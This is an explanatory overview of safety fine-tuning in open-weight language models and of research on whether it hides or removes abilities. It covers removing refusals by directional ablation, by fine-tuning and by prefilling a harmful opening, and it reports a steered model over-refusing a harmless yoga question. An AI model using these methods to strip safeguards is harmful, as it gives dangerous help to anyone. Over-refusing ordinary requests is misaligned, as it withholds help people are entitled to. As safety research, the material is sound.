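# What safety fine-tuning removes from a language model, and how to tell that a later version has been altered

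## Open-weight models and the ways their behaviour is changed

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), given the text so far. It writes by picking one token after another. Its picks depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer publishes the training data. One example is Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, points out that other people can retrain such a model to get past its built-in safeguards, and that nobody can contain it once it is released.

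### From base model to instruct model

During pretraining, the developer feeds the network a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Llama 2 was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since web pages contain both patterns. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute this problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. An instruct model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse some of them.

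That further training normally starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write prompts together with good answers, and the developer trains the model to make those answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) set aside millions of examples from other sources in favour of fewer, better ones, and stopped at 27,540. Even at the maximum of 4,096 tokens each, these would make up less than 0.01% of the pretraining text. However, a small amount of training can change a model a great deal, so the size of the training set is a poor guide to how deeply fine-tuning affects it.

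Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's preferences between answers, because picking the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one. The fine-tuned model produces several answers to a prompt, a person marks the one they prefer, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model then generates new answers, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the expected reward minus β times a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved since the start of this stage. Without the penalty, the model could begin to produce kinds of text for which the reward model's scores are meaningless. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues,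 annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, a base model more than a hundred times its size.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. RLHF's goal has an exact solution, in which the best model gives answer y to prompt x a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π_ref is the model before this stage and r is the reward. Rearranging this gives the reward as β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can therefore train the language model directly on the human choices. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest changes where the model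 has their order most wrong. DPO generates no new answers during training. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that this spares the developer some of the work that PPO requires.

Under the same formula, preference training deletes no answers, because it multiplies the old probabilities and never sets one to zero. With β at 0.1, if an answer scores one point below its rival, its odds against that rival fall by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, so for a user it effectively disappears. Two answers with equal scores keep the same relative odds as before. The formula describes the ideal solution, which real training only approximates. Real training changes weights that also serve other purposes, and this can have side effects. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT scored worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss they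 call an "alignment tax". Mixing some pretraining text back into the training reduced the loss considerably.

Developers now use these methods in sequence. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the next generation, describes six rounds of SFT and DPO, averaging the weights of several training runs at each stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training adds reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores an answer by checking whether it is correct in tasks such as mathematics.

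### Safety fine-tuning, as Meta did it for Llama 2

Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or avoid certain statements. It uses the methods above with different data. Llama 2 is an old model, but its developers documented the procedure unusually well. They chose not to remove toxic text from the pretraining data (an automatic classifier flagged about 0.2% of documents), partly because a model that has seen such text is better at recognising it. They therefore left much of the work of making the model safe to later training, which had three stages.

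In supervised safety fine-tuning, annotators wrote prompts that they expected to draw out unsafe answers, along with the safe answers the model should give. Touvron and colleagues added these examples to the general SFT data. The model learned the pattern quickly, and after a few thousand examples they switched to safety RLHF. In this stage, annotators compared several answers to an adversarial prompt and chose the safest, and a separate safety reward model was trained on their choices. In an example from the paper, an early supervised version is asked for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars and writes one that describes a robbery abroad and promises repayment. The version after RLHF declines the same request and offers to help with something else.

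In the last stage, safety context distillation, the developers put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of adversarial prompts and collected the safer answers that resulted. They then trained the model to give those answers without the sentence, so that the instruction's effect was stored in the weights. Because the method made some answers vaguer, they kept its output only where the safety reward model scored it above the original answer.

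In the ToxiGen test, the share of the 70-billion-parameter model's completions that were toxic fell from 24.6% before fine-tuning to 0.01% after. The testers prompted the model in a standard way, so these figures don't measure how much toxic text a determined user could still get it to produce.

### Capability and expressed behaviour

From here on, capability means what a model can do under the best prompting or training anyone has found, and expressed behaviour means what it does when asked in the ordinary way. Suppose a model can write decent limericks, and a developer trains it to reply that it cannot whenever someone requests one. Its expressed behaviour is now that of a model without the skill. But if someone gives it only the first line of a limerick and it adds four good lines, the training changed its reply to requests without removing the capability.

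Elicitation is any attempt to bring out a capability that a model does not show, whether by prompting the model, training it or editing its internals. One good limerick proves that a model can write them, but a hundred failed attempts don't prove that it can't, since a different attempt might succeed. Success after retraining is harder to interpret. A model that writes limericks after training on ten examples has probably recovered an ability it already had, but one trained on a hundred thousand may have learned the form from those examples.

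Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could summarise code and answer questions about it, but needed more careful prompting than InstructGPT, so the extra training brought out a capability. The opposite happened with Llama 2, whose third RLHF version was worse than earlier ones at composing rhyming lines, although nobody had intended this. Touvron and colleagues treated the decline as forgetting and repaired it by adding the best answers from all previous versions to the training data. They judged the decline by reading samples and give no figures. The repair does not show whether the third version had lost the ability to rhyme or had only stopped using it, because retraining could have fixed either problem.

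### Weights, activations and directions

Elicitation can also act on a model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes from each input. The weights, by contrast, stay fixed while the model runs. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token is represented by a vector (a list of numbers) that is updated as it passes through the network. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

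A real residual stream holds thousands of numbers per token, but a simplified one with only two can be drawn on paper. Each request is a dot, with the first number giving its distance east and the second its distance north. In this example, the east–west position reflects the topic, such as cookery or chemistry, and the requests the model refuses lie further north than the ones it answers. An arrow pointing north is therefore a refusal direction in this residual stream. A request at 3 east and 4 north has a component of 4 along the arrow. Subtracting that component moves the dot to 3 east and 0 north, which preserves the topic but removes the part associated with refusal. Directional ablation performs this subtraction inside a working model. In practice, the arrow may point at any angle, and a single arrow may not account for all refusals.

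### How a later version can differ from an earlier one

The vocabulary for such changes is a mess. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, list 48 techniques for adapting a trained model, and observe that "fine-tuning" alone may refer to updating every weight, updating only some layers, or training a small add-on called an adapter. For a comparison of two versions, the following kinds matter most:

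- Further fine-tuning, by any of the methods above. It can add refusals, remove them, or do something unrelated to safety.
- A direct edit to the weights, which someone calculates instead of training. Changing a single stored fact is one use, and writing a directional ablation permanently into the weights is another.
- Unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose specified knowledge or skills.
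- Pruning and distillation. Pruning cuts parts out of a network to make it smaller, as Meta did for the small Llama 3.2 models; distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. The smaller Llama 2 chat models learned partly from answers that the 70-billion-parameter version had produced.
- Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. It disturbs a great many weights slightly, and normally nobody intends it to change behaviour.
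- A new system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation) or a new chat template (the fixed format that marks who is speaking). Here the weights stay exactly as they were.

An operator can make a model more cautious by placing a safety sentence in front of every prompt or by training the same caution into the weights, as in Llama 2's context distillation. A user who sees only the answers may not be able to tell which method was used.

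Afdideh and colleagues also distinguish what a technique changes from why someone applied it. Refusals can drop without anyone intending to weaken a safeguard. For example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" in its training data and rebalanced them to correct an overly apologetic tone. The amount of computation a modification uses is also a poor guide to how much it changes behaviour. European Commission guidelines on general-purpose AI use a threshold of one third of the original training computation to judge modifications, but Afdideh and colleagues relay the objection that a direct edit can alter behaviour substantially with almost no computation.

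### What an outsider can get hold of

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access an auditor can have. Black-box access allows only queries, and grey-box access adds some internal information. White-box access covers weights, activations and the freedom to fine-tune, while "outside-the-box" access covers documents, code and data about how the developer built the system. Someone comparing two versions of a model needs a slightly different division, because it matters a great deal whether they also have the earlier one.

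With the weights of both versions, an outsider can examine which numbers changed, by how much, and how the change affects activations and answers. If the two files are identical, nobody altered the weights, and any difference in behaviour comes from the prompt, the template or the surrounding software. If they differ, the cause may be no more than quantization. Comparing weights is also the best way to check a model's lineage, meaning which earlier model's weights it came from, because a developer may train a "later version" from scratch and keep the name.

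An outsider who has only the later weights would naturally ask what the model can do now under the strongest elicitation available. Casper and colleagues stress that fine-tuning can uncover harmful capabilities that lie dormant in ordinary use. But the outsider has no baseline, so if the model cannot write limericks, they cannot tell whether it lost the skill or never had it.

Outputs alone could show whether a model's behaviour has changed, provided that somebody saved the earlier version's answers or can still query it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that access to outputs is the necessary minimum because the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues are less confident, because a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who sees only outputs also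 cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, and so may detect a change without being able to identify its cause.

Training records, if complete and honest, could show what the developer did, with which data and for what stated purpose, but they are rare. Ettinger and colleagues published the data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for every stage of Olmo 3, which makes it "fully open" rather than only open-weight. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) says that few open-weight models come with a checkpoint for each stage of post-training, and that this has held back research on what each stage does.

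How much the deeper levels of access add is partly an empirical question. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the game does not show which of them mattered. In their own experiments on detecting lies by four language models, Goyal and colleagues found that access to one hidden layer was crucial, but that access to more layers did not always help. Neither result comes from comparing two versions of one model, so both apply to that task only by analogy.

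### The two questions and the views on them

Views differ on what such changes do to a model's abilities. One view is that safety training hides abilities but leaves them in place. Another is that suitable training, or leaving the relevant material out of the training data from the start, can remove an ability permanently. Other critics argue that safety training unintentionally suppresses much more than harmful answers.

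Researchers disagree about whether an outsider can show that a later version of a model has been altered. Some believe an outsider can detect a change by examining the weights and activations. Others maintain that carefully comparing outputs is enough. Sceptics argue that nobody can verify how a developer trained a model without the training records.

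## The case that safety training hides abilities and leaves them in place

On this view, safety fine-tuning adds a thin control over a model's abilities without changing them. The model learns chemistry, programming and its other skills in pretraining, and the much shorter training that follows mostly changes when it uses them. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, call the added part a "wrapper" and argue that it creates the illusion of a changed ability. A refusal may therefore reflect only the wrapper, which makes it poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

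This case combines the claim that the ability remains with the claim that a small change can remove the control that safety training adds. The first could be true without the second, since a model could keep an ability under a control that is very hard to remove.

Rafailov and colleagues' formula for preference training sets no answer's probability to zero, which suggests that safety training hides abilities and leaves them in place, but real training could still destroy some of them. Researchers can test this by trying to restore an ability. If training only hid it, it should return after very little retraining, or after a change that supplies no knowledge.

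### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Nobody has a full list of what a commercial language model can do, so it is hard to show that fine-tuning removed an ability. Jain and colleagues therefore trained small transformers whose abilities they knew. In one experiment, they trained a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, then fine-tuned it to count only *b*. Every string in the fine-tuning data had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting each *a* as before and adding one.

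The model seems to have done that. After gentle fine-tuning it no longer gave the number of *a*s, but deleting 5 to 15 neurons (single units of the network) revived the old skill and damaged the new one. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could usually still read the number of *a*s. The evidence from retraining was weaker. The fine-tuned model relearned to count *a*s perfectly in about 3,000 steps, while a control model that had never learned this needed 4,500 steps and larger adjustments at each step. Where pretraining had included plenty of practice with *b*, so that the model did not need the trick, the old skill came back in 100 to 1,000 steps.

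The team then studied small language models that write children's stories. They taught models to include a plot twist on request, fine-tuned them to stop, and finally trained them to write twists again. The control was a model whose pretraining stories had contained no twists. One fine-tuned model and the control both started this last stage with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps the fine-tuned model had reached 56% and the control 31%, and after 300 steps they had reached 69% and 44%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, at 81% against 75%. A test of this kind needs a control and an early measurement, because results from the end of retraining alone don't show which model had the ability all along.

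These models are tiny, and the result depends on how much fine-tuning adjusts the weights. The probe recovered less when the adjustments were larger and the old skill was of little use for the new task. The finding therefore applies to fine-tuning with small adjustments, which is what developers normally use. Jain and colleagues call for methods that change abilities more deeply, and in particular delete unsafe ones, which is the aim of unlearning.

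### A control over the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for what controls refusals in two real chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B. Given 330 harmful instructions, the Llama model began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the researchers made the Llama base model begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The same opening cut the Gemma base model's share from 85.4% to 1.0%.

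The likely reason is that pretraining text contains many apologies that lead into a refusal, so a base model can already continue an apology into a refusal. Safety training can get most of its visible effect by making a few opening words probable, without changing anything that comes later. To check whether it does change later text, the team took prewritten harmful answers and measured, token by token, how far the chat model's probabilities had moved from the base model's. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after them. When the chat models were given the opening of a harmful answer, their rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

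Ordinary training data explain this fairly well. People who write model answers do not begin a harmful reply and then refuse halfway through. RLHF scores only the answers that the model produces, so if all of those open with a refusal, the model is never trained on what would follow a different opening. Further training can also remove the refusals quickly. Six weight updates on a small set of harmful examples raised the Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the first few tokens changed most. Six updates seem far too few to teach a model much about the wide range of harmful tasks in the test, so it could probably have written most of those answers before.

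Developers can train a model to suppress unsafe text beyond the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues found that models trained on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals held up better against several attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens more strongly than ordinary DPO, scoring 9.0 against 3.3 on the paper's measure, averaged over three models. These results are evidence against the claim that safety training can affect only the first few tokens. They don't show that it removes abilities, because a model may suppress an answer at every token and still be able to write it.

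### Directional ablation as a research instrument

Retraining always leaves some doubt about where a recovered ability came from, since the model may have learned it from the training examples. Directional ablation avoids this problem because it only removes a component from the model's activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used this method to study refusal.

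The researchers first run a model on harmful requests and on harmless ones, record vectors from the residual stream, and take the mean for each group. The vector r is the harmful mean minus the harmless mean. For example, suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, the harmful mean was (4, 5), and the harmless mean was (1, 1). Then r = (3, 4), and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way and has length 1.

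Ablation replaces each residual-stream vector x with

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx).

The term r̂ᵀx is the dot product of r̂ and x, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It measures how far x extends along r̂. In this example, x = (2, 1).

- The dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.
- The part of x that lies along r̂ is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6).
- Subtracting it gives x′ = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6).
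- As a check, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0, so x′ has no component left along r̂.

Both numbers changed because the arrow points at an angle to both axes. The subtraction preserves the component perpendicular to the arrow, in the direction (0.8, −0.6). For x, that component was 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, and it is the same for x′. A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so each subtraction removes one and leaves the rest unchanged. The reverse experiment adds r to the activations. In the toy case, this would move x from (2, 1) to (5, 5), further in the direction of the harmful requests.

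### What ablation revealed about refusal

Arditi and colleagues tried both experiments on 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating a single direction in each model sharply reduced refusals, and a separate classifier judged many of the new answers unsafe. Adding that direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

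Other abilities changed little. After the edit, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3's score went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on a test of mathematical word problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Scores on it fell consistently, from 61.8% to 59.5% in this model. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the test's questions on conspiracy theories and stereotypes are close to subjects that the models refuse to discuss.

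This is the best single piece of evidence that the abilities remain. The researchers computed r from requests alone and never gave the model a harmful answer to imitate, so whatever the edited model wrote had to come from what its weights already held. But an unsafe answer doesn't have to contain rare knowledge. The paper's example, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, is an invented news story accusing a US president of heroin addiction, which any model that can write news stories could write. Ablation clearly shows that refusal was blocking such answers. We would need a test of knowledge to tell whether it was also blocking expert knowledge of weapons.

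Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. They picked r from many candidates because it worked well, so the result shows that an effective direction exists, but not that it is the only one. They also leave open what the direction represents, which might be "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal. Young notes in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) that many models edited to stop refusing are publicly available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

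### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, put numbers on the knowledge question. Their team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, wanted to know how much more dangerous an open-weight model becomes once its safeguards are gone. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as the product of two measurements:

- Accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to such weapons.
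- The compliance rate, which is the share of 283 open-ended requests about biological weapons that the model answers, as judged by another language model.

The safety gap is this product after the removal of safeguards minus the product before it.

They tested five Llama instruct models, with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size, from around 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, although the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 complied with more. The modified models complied with up to 95%. The product of accuracy and compliance rate stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models. After the safeguards were removed, it grew with model size, and so did the gap between the modified and original models.

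Round figures from the two ends of the range show why. If compliance rises from 4% to 95%, a large model with 85% accuracy has a gap of 0.85 × 0.91, or about 0.77, and a small model with 55% accuracy has a gap of about 0.50. If anything, this understates the difference in knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would get 25% by guessing, and would score 0.25 on the combined measure if it complied with everything. The small model's accuracy is 30 points above that guessing rate, and the large model's is 60 points above it.

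The five Llama models differ in release (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3) as well as size, and Meta made the small ones partly by pruning. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family, which ranges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the Llama trend came from differences other than size, though two families are still a small sample.

Dombrowski and colleagues removed the safeguards by fine-tuning and, for all but the largest model, by ablation as well. Fine-tuning usually lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while ablation barely changed them. A malicious user can therefore use ablation to make a model compliant without making it much less capable. A developer who tests only the safeguarded version of an open-weight model learns little about what other people will be able to do with it.

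The study can't rule out that safety training deleted some knowledge, because it compares the instruct model with the same model after the removal of safeguards, and not with the model before safety training. If safety training had destroyed some knowledge of biology, and removing the safeguards did not bring it back, accuracy would look unchanged between the two versions. The results do show that the safeguarded models hold a good deal of relevant knowledge.

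### What a multiple-choice score can show about danger

The questions in WMDP are mostly harmless in themselves. They test knowledge that someone building a weapon would need, but a biology student might need much of it too. Models therefore rarely refuse them, and Dombrowski and colleagues prevented refusals from affecting the score by counting whichever of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability. The score measures how well a model can recognise the right answer among four options.

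Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, compared multiple-choice questions with open ones. They removed the options from all 3,668 WMDP questions, reworded them where necessary, and asked two 8-billion-parameter instruct models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each question several times. Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%, but both almost never refused in the multiple-choice version. Each model chose the correct letter about as often on questions it mostly refused in the open form as on questions it never refused.

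For those refused questions, this is direct evidence of a hidden ability, because the unedited model refuses to state a fact but can pick it out of a list. However, the Llama model attempted an answer to about nine in ten of the open questions, so refusals do not hide most of the knowledge that WMDP tests. Inferring hidden dangerous abilities from these results requires assuming that a model with the neighbouring knowledge also has the dangerous part.

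Epifantsev and colleagues also looked at why the format matters. They found a refusal direction in the Llama model and measured how closely the model's activations aligned with it, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Clearly harmful requests scored about 0.34 and harmless ones about 0.03. The questions that the model mostly refused scored between 0.11 and 0.12 in the open form and under 0.04 with options attached, close to the harmless level. The instruction to reply with a single letter accounted for most of the effect. Adding it lowered the probability of a typical first word of a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05.

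They then disabled the parts of the network that contributed most to choosing a letter, and the probability of that opening word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, which suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing. The effect is small, though, and did not appear in Qwen3. The comparison of formats is the more reliable result. A model that refuses may still score well on WMDP, so neither is evidence against the other.

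Neither of the two numbers that make up the safety gap measures whether a model can give correct help with a dangerous task. A model could comply with every request and get the crucial steps wrong. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their measure is too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model is as likely to be right about the requests it accepts as about the test questions. A better test would give the models realistic dangerous requests and check the replies against expert answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such test, and publishing one could be a security risk. The study gives good reason to think that relevant knowledge survives safety training and is easy to access, but we can only guess how much danger results.

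### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute that refusal runs through only one direction, which would make it a very thin control. They used gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains networks, to search for directions whose removal stops refusal but leaves harmless answers unchanged. The directions they found were more precise than the difference in means, which is computed from two averages. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, ablating the difference in means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1% to 52.8%, while ablating the new direction lowered it only to 56.7%. Some of the side effects that Arditi and colleagues reported may therefore come from using a slightly inaccurate direction.

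Wollschläger and colleagues also found whole regions of such directions, which they call cones. A cone contains every direction you can make by adding a few basis directions together in positive amounts. With two basis directions, the cone is a wedge, and every direction inside it controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Larger Qwen models appeared to support more dimensions than smaller ones.

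The directions in a cone could still all belong to one mechanism. Even when two directions are at right angles, later layers of the network can mix them, and the team found that ablating one such direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore looked for pairs in which ablating either direction leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed this stricter test, although each additional one was less effective. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, ablating four or more of them together removed refusal more effectively than ablating the single difference-in-means direction.

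Arditi and colleagues' own data contain a hint of the same thing. Their edited 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 62.9% of test requests without a system prompt, but to only 4.4% with Meta's standard safety instructions, so something other than the ablated direction was still producing refusals. Qwen models, whose standard system prompt is minimal, showed no comparable effect, but the team's further analysis suggested that the wording of the prompts alone does not explain the difference.

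The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made because a request is unsafe, beyond the model's abilities, or unclear. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were closer to one another than to the rest. Yet pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones (over-refusal). The paper explains this by a shared core of refusal features, with further features that shape the style of each kind. If so, a single direction can work well for turning refusal on or off even though it poorly describes everything refusal involves.

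Much of this dispute is about how many dimensions the control occupies. A handful out of thousands is still a small share, and Wollschläger and colleagues got harmful answers from the models whichever of the effective directions they removed, so their results give no reason to doubt that the abilities remain. The results matter more to anyone who wants to build a sturdier control, because protecting a single direction would leave the others exposed. Their search used example answers produced by ablating the original difference in means, so it may have missed mechanisms that work quite differently.

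### Recognising harm and refusing it

Since r comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests, it could represent harmfulness rather than refusal. Ablating it would then stop a model from detecting that a request is harmful, and the model would fail to refuse only as a result. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using three instruct models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

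They examined the activations at two points, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template before the answer begins. The informative cases were the model's mistakes, when it accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. At the end of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the template, they resembled those for accepted harmless requests. This suggests that the activations at the first point mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, and those at the second whether the model was about to refuse.

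An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this. They took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The right answer is no. Pushing the model's activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes. Pushing them along the refusal direction left the answer at no, even though the same push makes a model refuse ordinary requests. If the two directions represented one concept, both pushes should have changed the answer.

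This result corrects one reading of ablation but otherwise supports the view that safety training hides abilities. When the team fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the refusals went away but the harmfulness signal barely changed, so the models still recognized the requests as harmful. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) worked similarly, weakening only the refusal signal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that a harmfulness signal persists deep into a harmful answer and becomes easier to read as the answer grows, if one inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reads the activations there.

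Developers could use the surviving signal as a safeguard. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector that did about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to filter unsafe requests. This looks promising for models that companies run on their own servers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the detector.

### Safety data in pretraining

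All the evidence so far comes from models that learned to refuse after pretraining. If a developer mixed safety material into the pretraining text, its effects might spread through the network and leave no small part that someone could remove. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested this on versions of SmolLM2, an open-weight model with 1.7 billion parameters. One version was pretrained on the raw mixture, and another only on text that a classifier had rated safe. Others added unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary text, labels that mark text as harmful or safe, example refusals, or all three.

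The researchers ablated one direction in each version and counted how many of 50 harmful requests it refused before and after. The version with rewritten passages but neither labels nor refusals refused the most requests before ablation, but lost many of those refusals afterward. The version with all three kept nearly all of its refusals. Among ordinary open-weight models, Llama 3.3 lost many refusals and Qwen3 lost none, which was unexpected given earlier work on Qwen3's predecessor.

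The paper concludes that safety built on refusals alone is the most fragile kind. Its SmolLM2 versions don't directly test that, because the only versions trained on example refusals were also trained on the rewritten passages, and those versions held up fairly well. The evidence is stronger that versions trained on several kinds of safety data resisted this edit, while those trained on one kind often did not. Even so, fifty requests to one small model are weak evidence for a general rule, and removing a single direction is a mild attack. The study did not try fine-tuning, which Dombrowski and colleagues had used to overcome the safeguards of much larger models.

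In a November 2026 comparison of successive releases, Young found no uniform trend in how hard refusal is to remove. If developers had been spreading safety more widely through their models, refusal should be harder to remove from newer releases than from older ones.

Agnihotri and colleagues counted refusals but did not check the quality of the answers. This matters more here than in the other experiments because some of their models had never been trained on the unsafe text. Such a model may stop refusing after an edit and still be unable to give useful answers, and counting refusals would not distinguish it from a model that had the knowledge all along.

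## The case that an ability can be removed for good

People who think an ability can be removed for good accept that training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place. But they argue that an ability disappears if an intervention changes the weights that store the knowledge, and that it never develops if the relevant text is left out of the pretraining data.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) defines exact unlearning as producing a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the unwanted data. It calls this infeasible for large language models, so developers use approximations. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal for a single fact. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 and the training text had said so. If unlearning deletes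 the fact, the weights after unlearning should be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where I is the mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), U is the unlearning procedure, θ is the trained weights, and Y is the true answer. Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a real model, so researchers rely on indirect tests.

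### Unlearning in a trained model

Unlearning uses two collections of text. The forget set shows what the model should lose, and the retain set shows what it should keep. Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set instead. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.001, −log p rises from 0.7 to 6.9. It can rise without limit, so gradient ascent alone can wreck the whole model. Gradient difference therefore minimises

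L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + α · L_retain(θ).

The minus sign rewards the model for predicting the forget set badly. L_retain is the ordinary loss on the retain set, and α sets the weight of that loss. When α is zero, training is just gradient ascent on the loss on the forget set.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the activations. Li, Pan and colleagues proposed it in 2024, in the same paper as the WMDP test. Its loss is

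L(θ) = E_forget ‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖².

h_θ(x) is the activation vector at a chosen layer of the model during unlearning, and h₀(x) is the same vector in the original model. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, c sets the target's distance along u, and E is an average over the text. The first term pulls the activations for hazardous text towards an arbitrary point, which leaves little usable information for later layers. The second term keeps the activations for other text near their original values.

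Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers per token, with u = (−0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target is (−6, 8). A hazardous token whose vector is (2, 1) contributes 8² + 7² = 113 to the first term, and training shrinks this by moving the vector towards the target. A harmless token whose vector moves from (2, 1) to (2, 2) adds only 1 to the second average, which is multiplied by α.

Both losses reward a change in what the model computes for hazardous text. Neither measures whether the weights still hold the knowledge, so a model could reach a low loss with the knowledge hidden rather than removed.

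### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

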